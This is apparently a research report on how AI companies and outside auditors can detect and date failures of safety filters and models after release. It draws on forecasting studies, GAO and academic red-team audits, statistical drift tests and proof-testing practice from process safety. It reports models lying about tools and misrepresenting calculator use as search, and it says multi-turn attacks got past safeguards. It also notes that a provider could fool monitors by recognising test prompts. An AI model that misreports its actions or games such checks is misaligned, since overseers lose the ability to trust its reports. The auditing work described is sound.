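Even DeBERTa's recovery may be less useful than it seems. A set that contains both labels always includes the correct one, so a filter can reach full coverage by returning both every time, which decides nothing. Leong did not measure how often the sets contained both. The labeled examples were also all harmless, while the new prompts all counted as harmful. Reweighting harmless examples cannot show how a classifier scores harmful ones, so the method faced a harder task than its theory covers.

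Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers prevented the collapse for the two large classifiers. On a set of known jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, both collapsed again. Leong measured this recovery for only one kind of change, so a company would have to find a suitable size for its own filter. As a simple safeguard, it could count how many weights sit at the minimum and distrust the repair if nearly all do.

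### Forecasting live rates before release

Release tests and score monitors don't establish what error rate the company should have expected on live traffic. OpenAI has tried to forecast the equivalent rate for misbehavior by its models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations with the current model, remove its last answer from each, and have the new model write one instead. A grader with fixed instructions then counts how many of the new answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and these counts are the forecast. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model.

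The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before anyone on it had looked at the results. Some of them, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Kind of misbehavior | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
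| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

("Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation was no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue, though it was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. It was more useful where the rate changed by at least half, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. OpenAI was still using the method in September 2026, when it reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received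 about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol, another OpenAI model.

Williams and colleagues also separated the effect of changed traffic from other errors. They had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own period of use, and compared the rates:

observed / forecast = (observed / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / forecast)

The first ratio measures how far the simulation differs from the live system, and the second measures the effect of new conversations. Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Traffic changed between releases, but for these behaviors the change caused less forecast error than the simulation did. Forecasts from older conversations were less accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024,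 compared with 1.75 for recent conversations.

Such a forecast would add to a baseline record a written expectation for live traffic and the grader needed to check it, which a release test can't provide. If the observed rate matches the forecast in the first weeks but is four times as high six months later, something has probably changed since release. If it is four times as high from the first day, either the failure was present at release or the forecast was wrong. Small differences mean little, because half of OpenAI's forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 or more. Rates also changed while a single model was in use, often by more than they differed between successive models, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A company should therefore measure the rate several times soon after release.

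This study didn't forecast a filter's errors, and its accuracy figures may not carry over to one. An input classifier would be easier to simulate in one respect, since it only scores stored requests and uses no tools. The company wouldn't need labels to forecast the share of requests the filter will block. To forecast misses, it would need a large enough sample and a grader that finds harmful requests among those the filter passes. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and a filter's misses may well be that rare. Stored traffic also contains no attacks designed for a filter that doesn't exist yet, so the forecast would probably underestimate the misses that matter most.

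## What can an auditor outside the company establish?

An auditor outside the company can send requests to the live service and read the answers, but has no archived release version, no filter scores and usually no full list of updates. The auditor often can't tell whether a refusal came from the filter or from the model's own training. The service can also change while its name stays the same.

A single test shows that a failure exists, but not when it began. A failure found in June looks the same whether it was present at launch in January or an update introduced it in March.

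### One round of tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 to see whether they would help plan a terrorist attack. It ran one test on each product without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). All four products resisted somewhat, such as by refusing requests or suspending accounts. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators overcame this resistance and obtained usable information from each product in less than 12 hours.

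GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between products. A single success shows that an attempt can work but gives little information about how often attempts work. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%.

The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), and GAO released the results on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence*. By then the companies had changed their products. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that the newer model generally refused more often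 or offered safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

Replaying GAO's requests on a newer model helps to show whether OpenAI has fixed the weakness. To find out when the weakness began, OpenAI would have to replay them on versions older than the one GAO tested. A replay may make the newer model look safer than it is, because it repeats the same wording, whereas an investigator would have rephrased a request that the model refused. Other outsiders can't repeat the tests, since GAO withheld its prompts for safety reasons.

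### Comparing two versions

An outsider can learn more if the company keeps an old version available next to the new one. In 2023 OpenAI offered both a March and a June version of GPT-4, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared their responses to the same 100 sensitive questions. The March version answered 21% directly and the June version 5%, so GPT-4 had become stricter. The older GPT-3.5 became laxer over the same three months, with direct answers rising from 2% to 8%.

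Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, object that the study compared versions that OpenAI openly labeled as different, so it did not show that a service changes silently under one name. They add that the approach takes thousands of queries. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the study's prime-number test, in which GPT-4's accuracy seemed to fall from 98% to 2%. Every number in that test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the model's usual answer had changed, but its ability to recognize primes may not have.

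A filter test can be misleading in the same way, as Llama Guard 2's high catch rate on law was. An outsider therefore also needs to test the filter on harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, could compare two versions because Google released a new Gemini model partway through their study. One language model acted as the attacker, starting from a harmless topic and working towards a harmful request over up to 20 turns. Another graded the answers. Each version faced the same protocol, with 60 valid attacks. These are some of the numbers of successful attacks:

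| Kind of harm | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing child self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cyberbullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Terrorism (in English) | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Non-consensual intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All six kinds tested | 58% | 62% |

The overall rate hardly moved, while self-harm requests became much harder to get through and cyberbullying requests much easier.

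But the groups are small. If the two versions were equally weak on cyberbullying, a split as lopsided as 1 of 6 against 6 of 6 would occur about 1.5% of the time. With six kinds of harm, the chance of at least one such split is up to about 9%. The six attacks were also repeats of one goal in two languages, so they provide less evidence than six different attacks would. Across the audit, repeated attempts at the same goal, on the same product and in the same language, gave different results in 27% of cases, and in 50% for Gemini. The shifts justify a larger test, but don't yet establish which categories became worse.

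A larger test would be affordable. Steel and colleagues paid about $42 in fees to audit four products, not counting the cost of running the attacking model on their own hardware. Their comparison was done through Gemini's API, the interface other programs use to reach the model. The consumer app may have different safeguards.

### Testing again and again

An outsider who tests a filter regularly has more chances to raise a false alarm. A standard statistical test has a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The risk also grows when auditors add prompts in batches and check the result after each batch, because they stop the first time the result crosses the limit, even if it does so by chance.

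Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a method called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the service has changed. For each prompt, a scoring program rates the old version's answer and the current version's answer between 0 and 1, for example by how toxic they are. The gambler's wealth W then changes as follows:

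W(new) = W(old) × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]

Here b is the old version's score, b′ is the current version's, and the bet φ is a function that turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. In Richter and colleagues' test, a small neural network learns φ from the earlier prompts, so the gambler always chooses the bet before seeing the next answers. If nothing has changed, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the average factor is 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average.

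For a filter, a simple bet sets φ to 0.25 for a blocked harmful prompt and −0.25 for a missed one:

| Old version | Current version | Wealth changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Misses | 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 |
| Misses | Blocks | 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Same verdict | Same verdict | 1 |

The auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. In the earlier example, two filters disagreed on 5% of harmful prompts, and four out of five disagreements were new misses. After 16 disagreements, 13 of them new misses, the wealth is 1.5¹³ × 0.5³, or about 24. Reaching 16 disagreements takes about 320 harmful prompts. If the disagreements had split evenly, the wealth would have shrunk, because each pair of opposite disagreements multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

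The limit of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however often the auditor looks. In a fair game, the average final wealth is 1, even if the gambler can choose when to stop. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, and the chance of ever getting there is p. These wins contribute 20 × p to the average. Since wealth is never negative, 20 × p can't exceed 1, so p can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

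To see how many prompts the test needs, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small language models in stages, producing ten damaged versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected the least damaged versions within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. It needed only hundreds of prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

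They also repeated an ordinary test after every batch of 25 prompts. For two of the three models, it raised a false alarm in 2 of 24 runs, while the betting test did so in at most 1 of 24 runs for any model. That difference could be due to chance, so the case for the method depends on the proof.

An auditor may want to ignore trivial changes, so Richter and colleagues add a tolerance ε. They divide each factor by e^ε, which makes the gambler lose money unless the change is large enough. They set ε to the difference caused by changing how Llama 3 picks its words, and tested five versions trained further on ordinary tasks such as translation and writing code. All five had become more toxic, and the test flagged all of them. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than one trained to refuse less. Outside auditors therefore shouldn't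 skip a re-test just because an update had nothing to do with safety.

An outside auditor's main difficulty is getting the old version's answers to the same prompts, which the test requires. If the company is likely to withdraw that version, the auditor can collect answers to a few thousand prompts at release and store them. The auditor should use each stored answer only once. Otherwise, a borderline prompt blocked by chance on release day would look like a new miss every time it got through, and the test could indicate drift even if the filter hadn't changed.

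The test can also miss a narrow change. Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that ordinary prompts don't trigger. It will likewise miss a filter's new failure on one rare kind of request unless the prompts include that kind. The alarm comes some time after the change, so its date shows only the latest the change could have happened.

### Watching for silent changes

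Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect that a service has changed. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, and changes to the model usually shift them. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" every hour, request one token in reply and record these numbers. The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages from two neighboring periods of 24 samples each:

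S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

An S of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

In laboratory tests on 290 slightly altered models, this method could detect a single step of further training. It did a little better overall than repeating 100 algebra questions, and hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year instead of $332. All the methods tested had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of training that uses fewer resources and changes the model much less.

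They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model from a single provider, for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This threshold made the test much less sensitive than it was in the laboratory, so it would have missed small changes. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

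Hosts seem to have changed open-weight models more often than other models, even allowing for how much of the sample was open-weight. Endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 suspected changes in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, or about one every four years. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about one a year. A user who picks an open-weight model because its weights are fixed may therefore still get a service that changes.

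No one has confirmed these changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

A detected change isn't necessarily a safety regression. The provider may have installed different hardware, compressed the model to save money or changed its instructions, and the method can't distinguish between these causes. In one case, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text. The reply to "x" also can't show whether the service now answers more harmful requests or fewer.

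The method can miss the change that matters most for a filter. If a company raises a separate classifier's threshold from 0.65 to 0.9, more harmful requests will get through, but the model's log probabilities will stay the same. The method is more useful for a filter that reads the model's activations, because replacing the model can shift that filter's scores. An outsider should therefore run a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests on a schedule, and also right after any alarm.

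Providers can also make this monitoring harder. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the broker OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A provider could also recognize the letter "x" as a test and return stored numbers, though this could damage its reputation if anyone noticed.

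### What companies disclose

A company could spare outsiders much of this work by announcing its changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how well nine companies that offer their own models announce their changes. Abraham alone scored the companies, and Bucknall then checked the evidence for the scores.

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered names | 9 of 9 |
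| Publishes release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the service runs the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic is the only company that names the version it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 identifies a fixed version that outsiders can use, but some of its figures are the highest from several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 names the model only as part of a family, so an outsider can't match the results to a dated version such as the one from August 7, 2025.

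A model can change many times while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Changes are harder to track in chatbots, because none of the seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated model version its chatbot uses. An outsider who found one harmful answer in a chatbot in March and another in September would not know whether the same model produced both.

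Other hosts sometimes keep offering an old model after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. During those 143 days, an outsider who found a new failure could have tried the same input on the old model. This does not recreate the old filter, however, because hosts may use different filters. Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.

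Companies may also forbid the tests. Six of the nine have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms ban it, although the company got the best percentage score for disclosure. The other five have broader rules against using the service to develop competing products. An auditor who builds no such product may be safe under those rules, but could still lose access during a study that requires months of testing.

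### What would let an outsider date a failure?

How closely an outsider can date a failure depends on the available evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows about the start of the failure |
|---|---|
| One test today | It began today or earlier |
| The outsider's own tests since release | It began between the last test that the filter passed and the first that it failed |
| A dated list of changes | Which changes fall within that period |
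| A replay on the released version | Whether it was present at release |
| Replays on all later versions | Which version introduced it |

An auditor can establish the second row without the company's help, but someone has to start testing at release. Suppose an outsider sends the same harmful request ten times at the start of each month. The service blocks all ten attempts on March 1 but answers nine on April 1. If the company's list shows only one change in March, to the classifier, that change is probably the cause. Replaying the request on the versions from just before and just after the change would show whether it was the cause for this request.

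The company could run outsiders' inputs on its archived filter without giving them the filter, with a government institute present to check that the copy is genuine. If the company published a hash of the filter's files at release, the institute could compare the copy with it. The hosting service Replicate already identifies each model version by such a hash and keeps old versions available, so Abraham and Bucknall conclude that fixed, checkable versions are technically feasible.

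Current law requires little of what an auditor would need to tell drift from failures present at release. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the documentation of their general-purpose models up to date and to evaluate any of these models that pose systemic risks, including by adversarial testing. Under the voluntary code of practice for these rules, companies keep old versions of the documentation for ten years and generally update the safety reports on their most capable models every six months. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office. Neither the Act's rules for these models nor the code requires companies to keep a runnable copy of an old filter.

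Abraham and Bucknall criticize such rules for relying on terms like "material change" without tying them to clear changes in behavior. The European Commission gives a numerical threshold for substantial modifications, but it is based on computing power and applies mainly to further training of a model. Replacing a classifier or changing its cutoff takes almost no computing power, even if many more harmful requests then get through.

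California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. As passed, the law does not require them to repeat their tests after every filter update or to keep old versions runnable. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would place consumer chatbots under a new regulator. Steel and colleagues cite the shifts between the two Gemini versions as a reason to require repeated independent audits.

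Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to log every change to a deployed system's parts, including classifiers, instructions and routing, and to disclose each change within a fixed period. Large shifts in what a model can do or refuses to do would trigger a full re-evaluation. The proposal would also protect good-faith researchers from terms that forbid benchmarking. These rules would give outsiders a dated list of changes and the right to test, but would not let them rerun tests on the version originally released.

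## How do other industries find and count hidden failures by periodic testing?

Chemical plants and oil platforms rely on equipment that stands idle until something goes wrong. A shutdown valve may stay open for years while gas flows through it, and then has to close when a sensor detects dangerous pressure. If it has rusted in place, nobody knows until then, because a stuck valve looks the same as a working one. A gap in a safety filter is hidden in much the same way.

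Plants deal with this by proof testing, which means periodically testing an idle safety device for hidden failures. Staff order the valve to close and check that it does. Companies that follow two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industry, calculate how likely a safety system is to fail when needed. The time between proof tests is one of the main inputs to that calculation.

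### Which failures stay hidden?

The standards divide failures by cause. Random failures come from the natural decay of a part, such as a relay that wears out. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design, installation, operation or maintenance. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the examples of a valve installed in the wrong direction and a sensor calibrated wrongly before the plant started up. Staff usually find such mistakes in the first months, but some stay hidden until an emergency. Software faults are also systematic, and exist from the moment the code is written.

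A systematic failure can also begin after a system enters service, as when a technician switches off a sensor for maintenance in year five and forgets to switch it back on.

Many devices also run continuous automatic diagnostics. These detect faults such as a lost signal or a reading outside the possible range, but they can't show whether a valve that hasn't moved for a year would still move. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, therefore sort dangerous failures into those found at once by diagnostics, those found at the next proof test, and those found only in a real emergency. For a filter, automatically checking that every request received a score is a diagnostic, while sending it harmful requests and checking that it blocks them is a proof test.

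### The average chance of failure

Suppose a device works when installed and breaks at a constant rate λ. The chance that it has broken by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance is zero right after a test and rises in a nearly straight line to about λτ just before the next test, a time τ later, so its average is about λτ/2. NTNU's *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics* derives the result this way. Engineers call λτ/2 the average probability of failure on demand, because it is the chance that the device is broken when someone needs it.

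Some devices are already broken on the day of installation. If q0 is their share, then

average probability of failure on demand ≈ q0 + λτ/2

Strictly, the second term applies only to the share 1 − q0 that worked at first. With q0 at 1%, λ at 2% a year and one test a year, the average is 1% + 1%, or 2%. Testing after six months instead lowers the second term to 0.5% but leaves the first at 1%. If the first test finds all the initial failures and staff repair them, q0 then drops out of the formula, unless staff have to remove the device for each test, since every reinstallation can go wrong.

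Engineers have disagreed about whether q0 is large enough to matter. *Probability of Initial Failure for Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valves* (Goble, Bukowski and Gross, 2011) reports that many believed it was zero or negligible. A relief valve opens to let out excess pressure, so it fails dangerously when it stays shut. The Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, tests every relief valve before installing it, and its records helped to settle the question. *Investigation of Adhesion Formation* (Bukowski, Gross and Goble, 2013) examined tests of 1,000 new valves with stainless steel parts, none of which had been in service. In 462 of them, the parts that seal the valve had begun to stick together. Eight valves failed the test for this reason, and four of those were stuck so firmly that they counted as shut.

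Estimating q0 from used valves is harder. Bukowski, Goble and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg*, studied 195 tests of used valves at the same site, 13 of which found a valve stuck shut. They point out that a proof test shows when a failure was discovered, not when it happened, so they had to judge from the cause when each valve had failed. Corrosion takes time, so they counted the corroded valves as later failures. They had no such clue for two valves with stuck steel parts, so they did the calculation both with and without counting those two as later failures.

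If all 13 valves failed in service, λ is 13 failures in 738 valve-years, or 1.8% a year, and q0 is zero. If the two doubtful valves failed at the start or soon after, q0 is about 1% and λ is about 1.5% a year. At the site's average test interval of 3.8 years, the two assumptions give similar averages, 3.3% and 3.8%. With yearly tests, they would give 0.9% and 1.8%. So the more often a company tests, the more it matters which failures were there from the start.

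### Failures that the test can't find

These calculations assume that the test finds every failure. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, explains why many tests don't. Some devices, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, can be tested only by using them up. Others can't be tested while the plant is running, or can't be tested without exposing workers to toxic or flammable material.

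Let c be the test's coverage, the share of failures it can find, and L the time until a full overhaul that finds the rest. Failures of the first kind stay hidden for τ/2 on average and the others for L/2, so

average probability of failure on demand ≈ q0 + cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

The last term can easily be the largest. In one of Brissaud and Oliveira's examples, failures that the diagnostics miss occur 1.35 times per million hours. A proof test every six months finds 90% of them, and the system runs for eight years. If q0 is zero, the failures that the test can find contribute 0.27% and those it can't find contribute 0.47%. The tenth of failures that the test can't find therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the 0.74% total. Testing twice as often would lower this total to 0.61%, while raising the coverage from 90% to 95% would lower it to 0.52%.

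A company can estimate a quick check's coverage, the share of failures it can detect, from its own test results. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) gives the example of 24 oxygen sensors tested every three months for four years. Every fourth test was a full test, and the others were quick checks. The quick checks found 16 failures and the full tests found 35, for a total of 51. The quick checks covered only nine months of each year, so over twelve months they would have found about 21.3. Their coverage is therefore 21.3/51, or about 42%.

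The same method would work for a filter. A company might run a small automated test every month and a broad one, with human attackers, once a year. If the broad test keeps finding many failures that the small one missed, a good result on the small one is weak evidence that the filter works.

SINTEF treats blind spots somewhat differently. It defines a test-independent failure as a hidden dangerous failure that comes to light only in a real emergency, and adds the probability of one as a constant:

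total = average probability of failure on demand + probability of a test-independent failure

The constant doesn't depend on the test interval, so testing more often doesn't reduce it. For example, if staff test a gas detector by feeding gas through a special port, the detector responds correctly even when dirt has blocked the openings through which a real leak would reach it. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a failure of this kind, because tests from an ordinary customer account could not reveal it.

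A test can also miss a defect in the device itself. One relief valve at Savannah River passed its test when new in 2001, then failed in 2004 and again in 2007. When staff took it apart, they found it had contained the wrong spring since its original assembly. From the test results alone, an investigator would have concluded that the defect arose after 2001.

### Separating old failures from new ones

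Testers can estimate how many failures were present at the start by repeating the same test, even if nobody tested on the first day. Suppose an auditor divides a filter's work into 400 test cells, each a combination of a kind of harm, a language and a way of disguising the request. A cell fails if the filter's miss rate there is above an agreed limit. The first round, three months after release, finds 26 failing cells, and the company repairs them all. The next three quarterly rounds find 6 failing cells each.

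Every failure in a later round must have arisen since the round before, so new failures appear at a rate of about 6 a quarter. The first round came a quarter after release and would also have included about 6 new failures. The other 20 were there at release. In symbols, with N cells:

first round = q0 × N + λτ × N

later round = λτ × N

Subtracting gives q0 × N = 26 − 6 = 20, so q0 is 20/400, or 5%, and λ is 6/400, or 1.5% a quarter. The number of failing cells rose from 20 to 26 during the first quarter, an average of 23, and from 0 to 6 in each later quarter, an average of 3. Most of this filter's failures were therefore present at release, and a better release test would have helped more than testing more often afterwards.

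The estimate of 20 old failures is rough. If failures arise independently, a quarter that averages 6 new failures can easily have 1 or 11, so anywhere from 15 to 25 of the 26 failing cells could be old. To identify the old ones, the auditor has to replay the failing inputs on the archived release version. If the auditor can use both methods, the results should roughly agree, with about 20 of the 26 cells also failing on the archived version.

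The method depends on three assumptions, and each can easily be wrong for a filter.

The test and its grading have to stay the same between rounds. If the auditor adds harder items or uses a stricter grader in the second round, the test will reveal weaknesses that were there all along, and the calculation will count them as new.

The count of new failures is accurate only if repairs work. If the company leaves 4 cells unrepaired, they will fail in every round and be counted as 4 new failures each time. Failures can also be undercounted. If engineers train the filter on the same items it failed, it may pass those items but still miss similar requests, and the cell will be counted as repaired.

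The estimate assumes that new failures appear at a constant rate. If the company made hurried changes in the weeks after release, 18 new failures might have appeared in the first quarter instead of 6, and only 8 would have been present at release. If the change log lists no updates in the first quarter and several in each later one, the number present at release is probably above 20.

### How often to test

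Plants usually choose the interval by working backwards from a target. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. The lowest allows an average probability of failure on demand between 1% and 10%, the next between 0.1% and 1%, and so on. Rearranging the simple formula gives the longest interval that meets a target:

τ = 2 × (target − q0)/λ

With a target of 1%, a λ of 1% a year and no initial failures (q0 = 0), a test every two years is enough. If q0 is 0.5%, the company must test every year. If q0 is 1%, no interval is short enough, and the company must test the devices before installing them.

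The failure rate λ is often a guess at first, so companies revise the test interval as results come in. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) proposes a cautious rule for oil and gas installations. A company may consider doubling the test interval if the observed failure rate is less than half the assumed rate and the whole 90% confidence interval lies below the assumed rate. It must halve the test interval if the observed rate is more than twice the assumed rate and the whole confidence interval lies above the assumed rate.

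In one example, a company has 800 smoke detectors and assumes a rate of 0.8 failures per million hours, so it expects about 11 failures in two years. Staff found 2, which gives an estimated rate of 0.14 per million hours, with a confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.45. The company may therefore consider testing half as often. With 100 detectors, even two years without a failure would not have been enough evidence to justify testing less often.

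Hauge and Lundteigen warn that problems from manufacture and installation can raise the early failure count, and they recommend leaving out a start-up period. In the filter audit, averaging all four rounds gives (26 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4, or 11 failures a quarter, nearly twice the true rate of new failures. A company that used this figure would test more often than it needed to.

They also say that a company shouldn't decide from the numbers alone. A low failure count may only mean that the test is poor or that staff didn't record everything. When several devices fail for the same reason, such as a repeated calibration error, the company should look for that cause instead of testing more often.

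Operators are usually under pressure to test less often because proof tests can stop production. Oil companies often do the tests in batches during planned shutdowns for the same reason. In *Extending Pressure Relief Valve Inspection Intervals by Using Statistical Analysis*, Gross and Harris collected more than 500 test records for used valves with the stated goal of lengthening the intervals. But a later review, *Analysis of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2018), found that ten more years of data still did not support intervals longer than four to five years.

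Testing can also cause failures. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list wear, damage during inspection, and mistakes in putting a device back into service. SINTEF's examples include a safety function that staff leave overridden after maintenance. If each test has a chance ε of leaving the device disabled until the next one, this adds ε to the average probability that the device is not working, however short the interval is. Suppose ε is 0.5% and the failure rate λ is 1% a year. Yearly tests then give an average of 1.0%. Monthly tests take twelve times the work and lower it only to about 0.54%.

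Tests can leave a filter disabled, although they don't wear it out. Testers sometimes need a company to switch off the filter on their accounts, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. If nobody switches it back on, anyone who later gets access to one of those accounts can use the model without the filter. Every test should therefore end with a request that a working filter is certain to block.

### What carries over to AI filters

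The formulas were made for parts that decay. Carrone (2016) explains in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* that software doesn't wear out and that all its faults are systematic, so engineers can't calculate its reliability with methods that consider only random failures. An unchanged filter has a λ of practically zero on a fixed test set.

New failures still appear, but they come from updates, changed traffic and attackers. The 6 failures a quarter in the example are an average over such events. That average describes the past year fairly well, but the rate may differ next year because no physical process like corrosion keeps it steady.

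Engineers disagree about whether to quantify systematic failures. IEC 61508 generally requires calculations only for random hardware failures and relies on good procedures to prevent systematic ones. SINTEF objects that manufacturers often predict performance ten or more times better than plants experience, partly because they leave out systematic failures. SINTEF's approach is more useful for filters because nearly all filter failures are systematic.

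The formula τ/2 for the average time a failure stays hidden assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment between tests, but failures caused by software updates start on particular days. If a company tests on the first day of each quarter and updates the filter on the second, every failure caused by an update stays hidden for almost the whole quarter, about twice as long as the formula predicts. Testing the updated filter before deployment would prevent such a failure, and testing it right after would find the failure the same day. Hauge and Lundteigen say that companies should treat every software change as a modification of the safety system, which under the standards means going back to the appropriate design phase. Changes to the model that a filter monitors should be treated the same way.

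An unchanged filter can get worse as attackers find new methods, which happened to a jailbreak detector in Piet and colleagues' study. So besides testing after each update, the company needs to test on a regular schedule and include recent attacks. But new test items break the assumption that every round uses the same test. The company can get around this by counting new failures only on a fixed set of items. When a fresh set turns up failures, the company can rerun those items on the archived version of the filter.

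**Shared causes.** Plants often install two devices so that one can do the job if the other fails. If the devices fail independently and staff test them together, the average probability that both are broken is (λτ)²/3. When λτ is 10%, the average probability of failure is 5% for a single device and 0.33% for a pair. But some causes disable both devices at once. Brissaud and Oliveira assume in their examples that 5% to 10% of the failures found by proof tests have such a shared cause. At 10%, the pair's average rises to about 0.77%, mostly because of shared causes.

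With software, the share can be far higher. When the Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996, its guidance computer shut down because a number was too large for it to handle. The backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. Two classifiers trained on the same data may miss the same requests in the same way.

Shared causes also affect the count of failing cells. One badly chosen threshold could make 40 cells fail in a single round, after a year with hardly any failures. The auditor should therefore group failing cells by cause. If the 20 old failures in the example are all in one language, they reflect a single gap in the release test, and the range of 15 to 25 is unreliable because it assumed independent failures.

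The formulas for failure on demand are meant for devices that are needed at most about once a year. For systems in frequent use, the standards count dangerous failures per hour instead. A shutdown valve can be stuck for six months without causing harm if no emergency happens in that time. A large AI service may receive harmful requests every day, so a failing cell can let many of them through before the next test. Plant staff notice when a valve fails in an emergency, but a request that gets past a filter usually leaves no sign, so real use can't be relied on to reveal failures that the tests missed.

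### How long does a safety case stay valid?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence includes test results, so the argument gets weaker as those results age.

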